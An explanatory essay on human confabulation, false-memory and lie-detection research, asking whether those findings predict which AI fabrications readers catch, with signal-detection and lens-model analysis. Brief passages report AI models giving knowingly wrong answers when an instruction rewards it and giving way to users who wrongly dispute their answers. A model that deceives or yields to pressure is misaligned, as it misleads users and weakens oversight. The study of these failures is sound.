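# Does human confabulation research predict which AI errors people will catch?

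## What confabulation is and how detection is measured

Confabulation is giving a false account without intending to deceive or knowing that the account is false. Neurologists study it in patients with brain damage, and psychologists study milder forms in healthy people. Some researchers study how well listeners can tell a sincere false account from a true one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce false statements in fluent, confident prose.

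In *Qualities of the Unreal*, Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986) showed students slides of a traffic accident and then mentioned a yield sign that had not been there. About a quarter of the students reported having seen it. Similarly, in March 2023, a New York lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a court paper that cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, an appeals decision that no court had issued. Judge Castel found that ChatGPT had fabricated it. Does research on witnesses like those students predict which chatbot errors readers will notice?

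### Lies, false memories and fabrications

We can distinguish ways of getting something wrong by asking whether the statement is false, whether its source believes it, and whether the source means to deceive.

| | Is it false? | Does the source believe it? | Does the source mean to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Usually | No | Yes |
| False memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confabulation | Yes | Yes | No |
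| AI fabrication | Yes | No settled answer | Usually not |

The row for lies includes "usually" because a lie can be true. On the most widely accepted definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement she believes to be false and intends her hearer to believe it. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thought the man was somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there, so his lie was true. Someone who passes on a falsehood in good faith has not lied.

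A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or happened differently, which the person believes is real. A suggested memory is a false memory that an experimenter has produced by telling or implying that something happened, as with the yield sign. People seem to sincerely believe these memories. Loftus, Donders and colleagues showed slides of a burglary to 542 people in two experiments, gave them misinformation about some details, and timed their answers. Misled people answered from their "unreal" memories as quickly and confidently as from their real ones.

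Confabulation has the same three answers as false memory in the table, but it is an account a person gives rather than a memory they have, and it need not concern the past. *What is confabulation?* (Hirstein, 2009) traces the word to German neurologists of the early 1900s, who used it for amnesic patients reporting events that had never happened or had happened long before. Later writers extended it to patients who deny that they are paralysed or blind, and to healthy people, though some researchers still use it only for false reports of memories. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) gives a case that fits both the broad and the narrow use. Henry, who has frontal brain damage, says he has been married for four months when he has been married for 30 years. When asked how he has four children, he sincerely but falsely replies that they are adopted.

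Philosophers disagree about whether a confabulation has to be false. Hirstein imagines an amnesic patient who names the wrong day of the week four times in a row and then says, correctly, that it is Tuesday. The patient produced the fifth answer in the same way as the other four, so it seems arbitrary to classify it differently. Hirstein therefore doesn't require falsity. On his definition, a person confabulates when she believes and confidently claims something on bad grounds, and doesn't know the grounds are bad but should. Bortolotti also prefers a definition based on poor grounds. They are probably right if the aim is to explain what goes wrong in the patient. But research on detection needs the older requirement that the claim be false, because a listener who believes the patient about Tuesday hasn't made a mistake that can be scored.

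An AI fabrication is invented content that a language model states as fact. AI errors also include faulty reasoning, bad code and omissions. The test of belief is awkward to apply to fabrications. Shao (2025) argues in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that they come from a process with no beliefs or communicative aims, which would make it meaningless to ask whether the model believes what it states. Other researchers use a behavioural test instead. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), a model lies when it knows the right answer but gives a wrong one because an instruction or some other goal rewards it for doing so. By that standard, a model can do something very like lying, and a reader cannot tell from one false sentence whether it arose that way or from a gap in what the model had learned.

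### Why some writers say "confabulation" of AI

AI fabrications are popularly called "hallucinations", a term that a number of clinicians dislike. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) point out that a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external cause, and a language model has no senses. It makes things up, as a confabulating patient does. Smith and colleagues grant that "confabulation" is less familiar and less vivid, but say that it implies no consciousness. That claim is debatable, since a false memory is as much a state of mind as a false perception. In *“Confabulating” instead of “hallucinating” in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*, Benning adds that "hallucination" stigmatises people who do hallucinate.

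De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, take the same side but set limits to the comparison. The resemblance lies in observable behaviour, in the filling of gaps and the pull towards a coherent story, while the mechanisms have little in common. They also exclude a model that repeats an error from its training data, which they count as misinformed. Their caution matters for anyone who hopes to carry findings about human listeners over to AI. Two accounts can both fill a gap plausibly and still differ in every feature by which a reader might catch them out, so the shared name proves nothing about detection. "Fabrication" at least describes the output and leaves the model's inner state open, and about 40% of researchers preferred it in a survey cited by Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*

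Technical papers have meanwhile given "confabulation" narrower meanings that conflict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a model's output. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might name the right variant of a protein on one run and the wrong variant on the next. This definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them. Kim and colleagues use the word for nearly the opposite, an error that survives every rephrasing of the question and every change of sampling settings, with no sign of doubt from the model. They call an error a "semantic illusion" if some rephrasing or resampling corrects it.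 The sotorasib mistake is thus a confabulation in the earlier paper and a semantic illusion in the later one, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both. A person who reads a single answer can't tell whether it is stable without asking again.

### Hits, false alarms and bias

Suppose a reader goes through 100 accounts, 50 true and 50 false, and marks those she thinks are false. Each false account she marks is a hit, and each true account she marks is a false alarm. Here are three invented readers.

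| Reader | False accounts marked, of 50 (hits) | True accounts marked, of 50 (false alarms) | Right answers, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 20 | 5 | 65 |
| Wary | 45 | 30 | 65 |
| Doubts everything | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The trusting reader and the wary reader are equally accurate but make different errors. The trusting reader judges 75 accounts true when only 50 are. Psychologists call this truth bias, a tendency to judge accounts true more often than the evidence warrants. The wary reader has the opposite bias, and catches more than twice as many falsehoods but rejects 30 true accounts. The reader who doubts everything catches every falsehood, but her judgments don't distinguish true accounts from false ones. A report that gave only her hit rate, 100%, would make her look like the best of the three.

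Signal detection theory, which engineers first worked out for radar operators, separates the lean from the skill. The skill is discrimination, the ability to tell true from false apart from any general lean, and its usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. The trusting reader has a hit rate of 0.4 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, which gives −0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.03. The wary reader's rates of 0.9 and 0.6 give 1.28 − 0.25, again 1.03. Their discrimination is identical. What differs is the criterion, c, which is minus half the sum of the two z values: 0.77 for the trusting reader, −0.77 for the wary one. The reader who doubts everything has equal hit and false-alarm rates and so a d′ of zero. (Strictly, z is infinite at a rate of 1, and analysts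 move such rates slightly inward before calculating.)

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) reports how often AI models gave way when users disputed their answers, counting it as a hit when the user was right and a false alarm when the user was wrong. When users invoked authority, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Pro gave way in 56% of cases where the user was right and 5% where the user was wrong. When users simply persisted, the figures were 83% and 21%. The model's sensitivity (d′) was 1.724 in both conditions, while its criterion (c) fell from 0.725 to −0.074. Persistence therefore made the model more likely to yield than authority did, but no better at distinguishing correct objections from incorrect ones.

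Plain accuracy is also a weak measure because it changes with the base rate, the share of all items that are false. If the same readers judge 100 accounts of which only 10 are false, and their hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, the trusting reader now gets 85 right and the wary reader 45. Someone who believed every account would get 90 right and catch no errors. This matters a good deal for AI text, where errors may be rare and an experimenter may have planted many more of them than a user would ordinarily meet.

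When readers rate each account for credibility instead of sorting it into true or false, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. A d′ of 1.03 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.77 if the ratings of true and false accounts form two bell curves of equal width. Engineers also use AUC for automatic detectors, so people and machines can be compared when they judge the same items. Farquhar and colleagues' method samples several answers to one question, groups them by meaning, and treats widely varying meanings as a warning that an answer may be wrong. Across 30 combinations of task and model, it averaged an AUC of 0.790 at picking out wrong answers, against 0.691 for a simpler measure that also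 counted differences in wording.

### Why a judge succeeds or fails

A low d′ can mean either that the reader ignored good evidence or that there was none to use. The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised in the mid-twentieth century, separates these two explanations. In this model, a judge cannot see truth directly and has to infer it from cues, which are features of an account such as hedging, detail or length. Each cue has a validity, meaning how strongly it is related to truth, and a use, meaning how strongly it influences the judge. She succeeds only when valid cues exist and she uses them in the right direction.

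Later psychologists wrote the idea as a product. Leaving aside anything the judge picks up from outside the listed cues,

achievement = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

where achievement is the correlation between her judgments and the truth, Rₑ is how well the cues taken together predict the truth, Rₛ is how consistently she applies her own way of weighing them, and G is how closely that weighing matches the best one. Take cues that predict truth at 0.5, a judge whose weighing matches the best at 0.8, and a consistency of 0.7. Her achievement is 0.28, which is poor, although she has done little wrong. If Rₑ is zero, no amount of training in how to read the cues will help her.

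Both kinds of failure occur with human accounts. In the yield-sign experiments, descriptions of the suggested sign were longer than descriptions of the real one, but no judge gave length as a reason for doubt, so a valid cue went unused. The other kind appears in the case of MG, a patient described in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*. While waiting for a brain scan, MG told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who was being admitted, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. The story was so ordinary that it is hard to see what should have alerted him unless he knew something about MG's day.

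### Falsehoods, liars and machine authors

Studies of "detection" set people at least three different tasks, and doing well at one doesn't guarantee doing well at another. Two of them are judging whether a statement fits the facts and judging whether the speaker believes it. A perfect lie detector would catch Sartre's prisoner, whose statement was true, but not the students who sincerely but wrongly remembered the yield sign. A perfect fact-check would catch the students but not the prisoner. Signs of guilt or strain are little help when the speaker is hiding nothing, so figures on how well people catch liars can't simply be used to estimate how well they catch sincere mistakes.

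Recognizing that a machine wrote a text is another separate task. Much AI text is true, and people also write much that is false, so a reader who correctly identifies a page as a chatbot's work still does not know which sentence on it is wrong. In the *Varghese* matter, the airline's lawyers looked for the cited cases and could not find them, which did not require detecting a liar or a machine.

The question matters because scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided, often still depends on a person noticing that something is wrong. One view is that the human findings carry over, so readers will miss AI errors for much the same reasons that listeners miss false memories. A second is that an AI's wording is a poor guide to its accuracy, so readers would be relying on cues that are no longer valid. A third is that the wording matters less than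 what readers already know and whether they check.

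## How people come to give sincere but false accounts

A listener who has only the account to go on can catch a false one only if it differs from a true one. The difference depends on how the speaker produced the account. Someone who remembers a real event but places it in the wrong decade may give a quite different account from someone who works out a plausible reason for what he just did, or who mistakes an imagined scene for a memory.

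### Brain injury and unchecked memories

*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* explains that clinicians call a confabulation provoked if it answers a direct question and spontaneous if nothing external prompts it. Henry's account of his four-month marriage was provoked. Moscovitch's *Confabulation* includes a 1987 interview with the same patient, there called HW, who had widespread damage to both frontal lobes after surgery for a brain haemorrhage. HW laughed when he heard himself claim to have four children ("Not bad for 4 months!") and agreed that his story was a little strange, but he kept to it. He also said his father was 95 or 96, although both his parents had died years earlier in their 70s.

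Moscovitch calls HW's claim that he had been married four months a primary confabulation, because HW gave it as an honest answer to a question. His claim that his children were adopted was secondary, because he knew he had grown children and had to reconcile them with so short a marriage. On an old theory, patients confabulate to cover gaps in memory and avoid embarrassment. That could explain the adoption story, but not why HW said four months. The theory also implies that patients would invent answers to questions such as what they did on 13 March 1985. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites studies in which patients said they didn't know, as healthy people do. So when de Boer and colleagues liken chatbots to confabulating patients because both fill gaps, they are describing only part of what patients do.

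Moscovitch himself attributes confabulation to a failure of retrieval. In his account, a cue such as a name or a photograph may bring a memory to mind automatically. If it doesn't, the person searches deliberately, using what she already knows. To recall last Easter, she might start from where her family usually goes. Either way, she then checks whether the memory answers the question and fits with everything else she knows, and she searches again if it doesn't. Frontal damage impairs both the search and the checking. A patient who searches badly retrieves the wrong memory, and because he also checks badly, he reports it. The theory also explains why these patients' most common error is to give no answer, since a poor search often turns up nothing.

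Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa later added a quicker check, a "feeling of rightness" that comes with a memory before any deliberate reasoning. Confabulating patients have this feeling about the wrong memories, so they see no reason to check further. Their deliberate checks may still work if something prompts them to use them. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes a trial in which patients confabulated less after a few weeks of treatment and felt unsure of the few confabulations that remained.

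Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, offers a different theory for patients who act on their confabulations. One, a retired psychiatrist, believed she worked at the clinic where she was being treated and kept leaving therapy sessions to see her own patients. Such ideas mostly come from the person's real past, often from habits. Schnider thinks these patients have lost a filter that marks a memory as irrelevant to the present. The psychiatrist never found the patients she expected, but she didn't learn from their absence.

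In his test for the filter, people look at a long series of pictures and point out any that repeat. They then see the same pictures in a second run and must point out only those that repeat within that run. Every picture now looks familiar, so familiarity doesn't help. Healthy people can still do the task, as can amnesic patients who don't confabulate, but patients who confuse reality report more and more repeats that haven't happened. When a patient's performance recovered, the confabulations stopped too. Recordings of electrical activity in healthy brains suggest that the filter acts 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, before the person recognises it at 400 to 600 milliseconds. If that is right, an unfiltered memory feels current from the start, so the patient has no reason to doubt it.

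Moscovitch had objected to earlier theories that attributed confabulation to confusion about time. Some confabulations are pure inventions, and some concern history, geography or fairy tales rather than the patient's own life, so memories misplaced in time can't account for all of them. But Schnider's theory covers a narrower group of patients, and he and Moscovitch may each be right about different patients.

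### Reasons people invent for what they did

HW's account of the adoptions was an attempt to explain something that made no sense to him. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux saw much the same thing in the 1970s in a patient known as P.S. To treat his epilepsy, surgeons had cut the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The researchers flashed a picture of a chicken claw that only his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, could see, and a snow scene that only his right hemisphere could see. They then asked him to point to related pictures, and he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

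The left hand of P.S., a split-brain patient, chose a shovel to go with a picture of snow that the speaking left half of his brain had not seen. He gave a reason for the choice instead of saying he didn't know why he had made it. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that produces reasons for actions even when it has no access to their real causes. A single split-brain patient can't show how often this happens in other people.

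Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often give sincere but false accounts of why they acted as they did. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own behaviour with the same general beliefs they would use to explain a stranger's. To test this, they described several of their experiments to outsiders and asked what would influence someone in that situation. The outsiders' guesses closely matched the reasons participants had given for their own behaviour.

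Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that people in such experiments usually see only one condition, so they can't learn what the experimenters learn by comparing groups. This is a fair objection to claims about how blind people are to their own reasons, but it matters less for a listener. A speaker who infers her reasons from general beliefs will be right only when those beliefs happen to fit the case, and she will sound the same either way.

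Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues designed an experiment in which some of the reasons people gave for a choice had to be wrong. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at once. Counting every later claim to have noticed something odd, they detected no more than 26%. The researchers called this failure choice blindness.

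Most participants explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. Raters then read the transcripts without knowing which explanations followed a swap, and scored each explanation for emotion, specificity and certainty. The scores for real and swapped choices did not differ on any of the three.

This result may mean that people can make up a false reason as fluently as they can report a true one. Or they may have been making up reasons for their real choices too, in which case the experiment compared one set of invented reasons with another. (The same concern applies to language models' explanations of their own reasoning.) Either way, the raters had no way to tell the two sets apart. The stakes were low, however, and someone explaining a choice of career or spouse would presumably have more real memories to draw on.

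### Telling a memory from something imagined

The people in those experiments could explain themselves without remembering much. A witness, however, has to decide whether something in her mind came from the world or from her own thinking. *Reality Monitoring* (1981), by Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye, sets out a theory of how people do this. It starts from the idea that a memory doesn't record where it came from, so people have to infer its origin from its contents.

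Memories of things a person has seen or heard should contain more sensory detail, such as colours and sounds, and more about the place and time. Memories of imagined things should contain more traces of the thinking that produced them, such as the effort of picturing a scene or reasoning about what must have happened. The two kinds differ only on average, and they overlap. A scene that someone has imagined vividly and often can gain the detail of a real one, and if it came to mind without effort, the memory will contain little trace of the thinking. Johnson and others later extended the theory, under the name of source monitoring, to other confusions, such as whether a person saw something or heard about it from a friend.

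Besides detail, people consider whether the event is plausible, whether it fits what else they know, and how much evidence they need before they call it a memory, according to the summary of Johnson's later work in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016). Johnson therefore expected more mistakes when something increases the imagery, keeps contrary information out of mind or brings in features of real events. Most of these judgements are slower and more deliberate than Schnider's filter. Schnider notes that tests of source memory draw on a different part of the frontal lobes and don't predict which patients will act on their confabulations.

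### How often suggestion creates a memory

In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published an experiment that combined nearly all the conditions for a source-monitoring error. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes the method. A parent or older sibling supplied three true stories about each of 24 people and confirmed that the person had never got lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five. The researchers added a false story in which the person did get lost at that age and a kind elderly woman rescued them. It named a place where the family really used to shop. Participants read all four stories, presented as their relative's recollections, wrote down what they remembered, and tried to recall more in two interviews. Six of them (25%) came to report the false event in full or in part.

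According to one model that Drouin and colleagues discuss, a person must do three things to form a false memory: find the event plausible, build up a picture or story of it, and then forget that someone else suggested it. Repeated interviews give her time to do the last two.

Critics complained for years that the sample was small and that a "partial" memory was never defined. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 people and published their plans, definitions and transcripts. They coded 15% of participants as having a false memory after the written stage, 19% after the first interview and 35% after the second. Most of these were partial memories, for which any element of remembering, however minor, was enough.

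Before revealing the trick, the researchers also asked participants whether they remembered being lost. Only 14% said yes, and another 52% said they didn't remember it but believed it had happened. The coders also counted more true events as remembered than the participants did (87% versus 75%), but the gap was much wider for the false event. Mock jurors who read the transcripts believed many of the accounts.

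In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin re-examined the 43 transcripts that the coders had counted as false memories. They split the invented story into six core details, including being lost, crying and the elderly woman, and checked which ones each person explicitly recalled. On average, people recalled fewer than two. Of those with a "full" false memory, 20% did not recall being lost, and neither did 58% of those with a "partial" one. About half of the 43 also described something similar that may really have happened to them. In their Scientific American article, *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, Andrews and Brewin quote a participant who didn't really remember the suggested event but said that getting lost in the shop was "a regular occurrence". Five people were left after they excluded cases with too few details, a possible real-life source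 or no memory by the participant's own report.

| Standard for a false memory | Share of the 123 participants |
|---|---|
| Coders: full or partial memory | 35% |
| Coders: full memory only | 8% |
| Participant says she remembers the event | 14% |
| Andrews and Brewin's combined criteria | 4% |

Wade and colleagues reply in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025) that all memories are partly reconstructions, so false ones should be expected to contain pieces of real experience. Excluding every report with such a piece would exclude genuine false memories too. They add that even a low rate of false memories can matter in practice. In *Who Got Lost in the Mall?* (2025), Murphy and Greene criticize the list of six core details, as Drouin and colleagues recount. One detail was the child's age, which nobody with a full memory mentioned, so it is unsurprising that nobody recalled all six. The count also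 gave the mall's name as much weight as being lost.

Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, criticize both teams' coding for low agreement between coders. Kappa, which measures how far coders agree beyond chance, was 0.60 for Murphy and colleagues and as low as 0.49 in the reanalysis. Researchers usually want at least 0.7 or 0.8. With agreement that weak, another team could follow either set of instructions and get a different rate.

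The 4% is probably too low, because a person can sincerely misremember an event and get most of the suggested details wrong. The 35% is too high as a count of people who believed they were remembering. The 14% seems the most useful of the four figures for research on sincere false accounts, because it comes from the participants themselves, and only they could know whether they believed they were remembering. However, up to three of the 123 may have been recalling something real, since they remembered the event from the start and still said so after the researchers told them it was invented. A further half of the sample would have said in good faith that they had once been lost in that mall.

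The same argument had taken place in the wider research. Brewin and Andrews reviewed the implantation studies and found that on average 47% of participants had some recollection of the suggested event, but only 15% had what they counted as a full memory. Nash, Wade and colleagues replied in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* (2016) that the true figure was higher and that false memories grow richer with each interview. Andrews and Brewin answered in *False Memories and Free Speech* (2016), citing a study in which participants denied having 41% of the memories that observers had attributed to them, but disagreed only 9% of the time when observers saw no memory. A separate project, which Murphy and colleagues cite, recoded the transcripts of eight experiments using a single scheme. It found that about 30% of people had false memories and another 23%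 accepted the suggestion to some degree.

The highest figure comes from Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter, who in 2015 told students that they had committed a theft or an assault in their early teens. The interviewers applied social pressure, claimed to have evidence, and had students picture the scene. By the third interview, Shaw and Porter counted 70% of those accused of a crime as having rich false memories of it. Drouin and colleagues report that when Wade and colleagues recoded the same interviews with two other schemes, which separate remembering an event from merely believing in it, the rate fell to 30% on one and 26% on the other. Many of the remaining students had apparently accepted the accusation and speculated about how it might have happened. Such a false belief could still do harm, and Andrews and Brewin agree that it might be enough to start a police investigation.

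### The traces each mechanism should leave

| How the account arises | What it is made from | What a listener might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Failed checking after brain injury | Real memories that don't answer the question | Clashes with known facts or within the story, told without doubt |
| Failed reality filtering | Old habits and routines | Lifelike detail from the wrong time or place, told without doubt |
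| Explaining one's own behaviour | General beliefs about why people act | Nothing, as long as the reason is plausible |
| Source-monitoring error, including suggestion | Things imagined, heard or read | Less sensory and contextual detail, more signs of reasoning |

Contradictions are a weaker clue than HW's interview suggests. Moscovitch writes that confabulations are coherent and commonplace as often as they are bizarre, and that listeners can detect the coherent ones only by asking relatives or comparing what the patient said on another day. Both methods check the facts of the account and don't depend on its wording.

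Murphy and colleagues' data allow a test of the last row. The people coded as having a false memory rated its clarity at 3.2 out of 10 on average, against 6.1 for their true memories. They reported less sound and less feeling in it, as Johnson and Raye would predict, though the difference for sound was small (2.7 against 3.4). They also had doubts about it, rating their willingness to testify to the false event at 3.5 out of 10, against 6.7 for true events. When the researchers announced that one of the four stories was invented, 85% of all participants identified it.

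These figures compare each person's false memory with her own true ones, but a listener often hears only one story and can't make that comparison. The figures also include many people who, when asked, said they didn't remember the event. Among those who said they did, willingness to testify to it rose to 5.3, compared with 7.2 for true events. That group was very small, but the increase suggests that the more sincerely someone believes a false memory, the less her doubt will show that it is false.

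Length is an even less dependable clue. In the written stage of the mall study, people used about 44 words for a false memory of being lost and 83 for a true event. But in the yield sign experiments, people who had only had the sign suggested to them described it at greater length than people who had seen it. Perhaps people have more material to reason from when asked about one object in a scene they really saw than when asked about a whole event that never happened.

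## How well listeners detect false memories and lies

Descriptions of false memories differ a little, on average, from descriptions of true ones, but few researchers have tested whether listeners can use the differences. Schooler and colleagues ran the most detailed test, in which students tried to tell descriptions of a real yield sign from descriptions of one mentioned only in a misleading question.

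### Descriptions of a road sign

The descriptions came from their first experiment, in which students watched 20 slides of a traffic accident. For 90 of them, one slide showed a red Datsun beside a yield sign, and 68 later said they had seen the sign. The other 85 saw the same slide without the sign. They were then asked on a questionnaire whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the yield sign, and 21 later said they had seen the sign. Everyone who reported seeing the sign described it in writing.

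| Feature of the description | Real sign (68 people) | Suggested sign (21 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Says what the sign looked like | 41% | 19% |
| Says where it stood | 59% | 52% |
| Mentions the writer's own thoughts | 3% | 29% |
| Mentions what the sign was for | 1% | 14% |
| Contains a hedge, such as "I think" | 12% | 38% |
| Average length | 18 words | 25 words |

When the two groups described a white building that really was in the slides, their descriptions were about equally long, so the students who described a suggested sign weren't wordier in general. Schooler and colleagues suspect that these students had no vivid image of the sign and made up for it by explaining why they thought it had been there.

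All but one of these features are valid cues, but they are weak. A judge who labeled every description containing a hedge as suggested would catch 38% of the suggested descriptions and wrongly reject 12% of the real ones. With equal numbers of each, she would be right 63% of the time. But the experiment produced 68 real descriptions and only 21 suggested ones. Eight of each contained a hedge, so a hedged description was as likely to be real as suggested.

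In Experiment 3, 16 psychology students read 21 descriptions of each kind, knowing that half were suggested. They correctly classified 59% of the suggested descriptions and 60% of the real ones. If we count a suggested description marked as suggested as a hit, the hit rate is 0.59 and the false-alarm rate is 0.40, so

d′ = z(0.59) − z(0.40) = 0.23 − (−0.25) = 0.48

To turn this into an AUC, we divide d′ by the square root of 2 and find the share of the standard bell curve that lies below the result:

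AUC = Φ(0.48 / √2) = Φ(0.34) = 0.63

A typical judge who saw one suggested and one real description would therefore pick out the suggested one about 63 times in 100. This figure is approximate because it pools 16 judges, and pooling judges who differ in how readily they call a description suggested usually makes them look somewhat worse at telling the two apart than they are. The estimate also assumes two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of description, which nobody can check because the judges sorted the descriptions instead of rating them.

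The judges also wrote down a reason for each decision, so we can compare the cues they used with the valid ones. They mostly mentioned how confident the writer seemed and whether she described the sign's appearance, which were both valid cues, and none mentioned length. They also gave the sign's location as a reason in 26% of the cases where they judged a description real, although location hardly distinguished real descriptions from suggested ones. They disagreed about what it meant when a writer mentioned her own thoughts, citing it for 34% of their "suggested" decisions and 22% of their "real" ones.

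Experiment 4 tested whether telling judges what to look for would improve their accuracy. Forty new students classified all 89 descriptions, knowing that about three in four were real. Half first read a short list of the differences between real and suggested descriptions found in Experiment 1. Judges who read these hints caught 60% of the suggested descriptions, compared with 50% for those who didn't. Both groups classified 63% of the real descriptions correctly, so the hints improved discrimination rather than just making judges more suspicious. Judges in both groups were also a little more confident when they were right.

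This test had an obvious problem, since the hints were about the same descriptions that the judges were reading. In Experiment 5, Schooler and colleagues therefore gave the same hints to judges of a different set, in which high school students had described a real or suggested stop sign. Judges without hints classified 46% of the suggested and 48% of the real descriptions correctly, slightly below chance. Those with hints classified 52% and 57% correctly. The hints therefore helped with the new descriptions, but only moved judges from just below chance to just above it. The descriptions gave judges very little information, averaging 7 words for the real sign and 13 for the suggested one.

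### Videos of whole events

People might do better with a longer account and a speaker they can see. In *Pinpointing Reality* (2002), Mary Ann Campbell and Stephen Porter showed observers videos of people recalling true and false emotional events from childhood. The observers correctly identified 60% of the false memories and 53% of the true ones, according to Shaw (2020), in *Do False Memories Look Real?* The more accurate observers said they relied on more cues, especially nonverbal ones. There was also some evidence that educational material about false memories made people's judgments worse.

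Shaw's two studies used videos of eight people from the experiment in which she and Porter had persuaded students that they had committed a crime or lived through another upsetting event. Each person described one true and one false event from early adolescence. The false events were an assault, an animal attack or the loss of a large sum of money, and the true ones included frightening dental surgery and a mother's death. Shaw chose pairs of accounts that were similar in length. All eight false accounts had also counted as false memories when Wade and colleagues recoded the interviews, so the students were not just going along with an accusation.

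Each observer watched both of one person's videos, which lasted about ten minutes each, and said after each whether the event had really happened. In Study 1, 124 observers in Canada classified 57% of the false memories and 61% of the true ones correctly. In Study 2, 82 observers in England managed 44% and 63%. (In her abstract, Shaw gives 61% as the figure for false memories in Study 1, but her results table shows that it belongs to the true ones.)

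Shaw concludes that observers do no better than chance at detecting false memories. She compared the share of false memories they caught to 50%, but that share depends partly on how readily they call any memory false. Observers in Study 1 rejected 57% of the false memories and 39% of the true ones, which gives a d′ of 0.47, almost the same as for the judges of the yield sign. When Shaw then told them that exactly one of the two memories was false, 65% picked the right one. Study 1 therefore suggests that observers have a weak ability to detect false memories, rather than none.

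Study 2 is harder to interpret. Observers again rejected more of the false memories than of the true ones, though the gap was small (44% against 37%). But when they had to say which of the two memories was false, only 32% got it right. Guessing would be right about half the time, so an inability to tell the memories apart doesn't explain the result, and neither does anything in the study's design.

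In Study 2, some observers had only the sound or only the picture. Those with both caught 53% of the false memories, those with only the picture 45%, and those with only the sound 32%. But the sound-only group had just 28 people, and the differences could easily be due to chance. No cue observers reported using was linked to accuracy in both studies. Their confidence was related to their accuracy in Study 1 but not clearly in Study 2.

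The table puts these experiments on one scale. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, as for Experiment 3, and are just as approximate.

| Experiment | False accounts judged false | True accounts judged false | d′ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schooler, yield sign (Experiment 3) | 59% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Schooler, yield sign, no hints (Experiment 4) | 50% | 37% | 0.33 | 0.59 |
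| Schooler, yield sign, hints (Experiment 4) | 60% | 37% | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Schooler, stop sign, no hints (Experiment 5) | 46% | 52% | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| Schooler, stop sign, hints (Experiment 5) | 52% | 43% | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Campbell and Porter | 60% | 47% | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Shaw, Study 1 | 57% | 39% | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Shaw, Study 2 | 44% | 37% | 0.19 | 0.55 |

Ten minutes of video thus gave people no clear advantage over a sentence or two about a road sign.

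### Listeners who have no warning

The observers in all these experiments knew that some accounts might be false, but jurors and relatives often get no such warning. A mock-jury study by Murphy and colleagues came closer to ordinary conditions. In it, 1,006 Irish adults read extracts from the interviews about being lost in a shopping mall, knowing only that the researchers were interested in how people perceive others' memories. Each read one extract about a true event and one about the false event, from different speakers. For each extract, they judged whether the event had happened and whether the speaker remembered it or believed it had happened.

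The mock jurors judged that the speaker was remembering the false event in 39% of cases, but speakers had claimed to remember it in only 12% of the extracts. Jurors were also fairly willing to believe that the event had happened, and a speaker's own belief made them more willing.

| What the speaker had told the researchers | Jurors who believed the event happened |
|---|---|
| She remembered it | 70% |
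| She didn't remember it but believed it happened | 60% |
| Neither | 58% |

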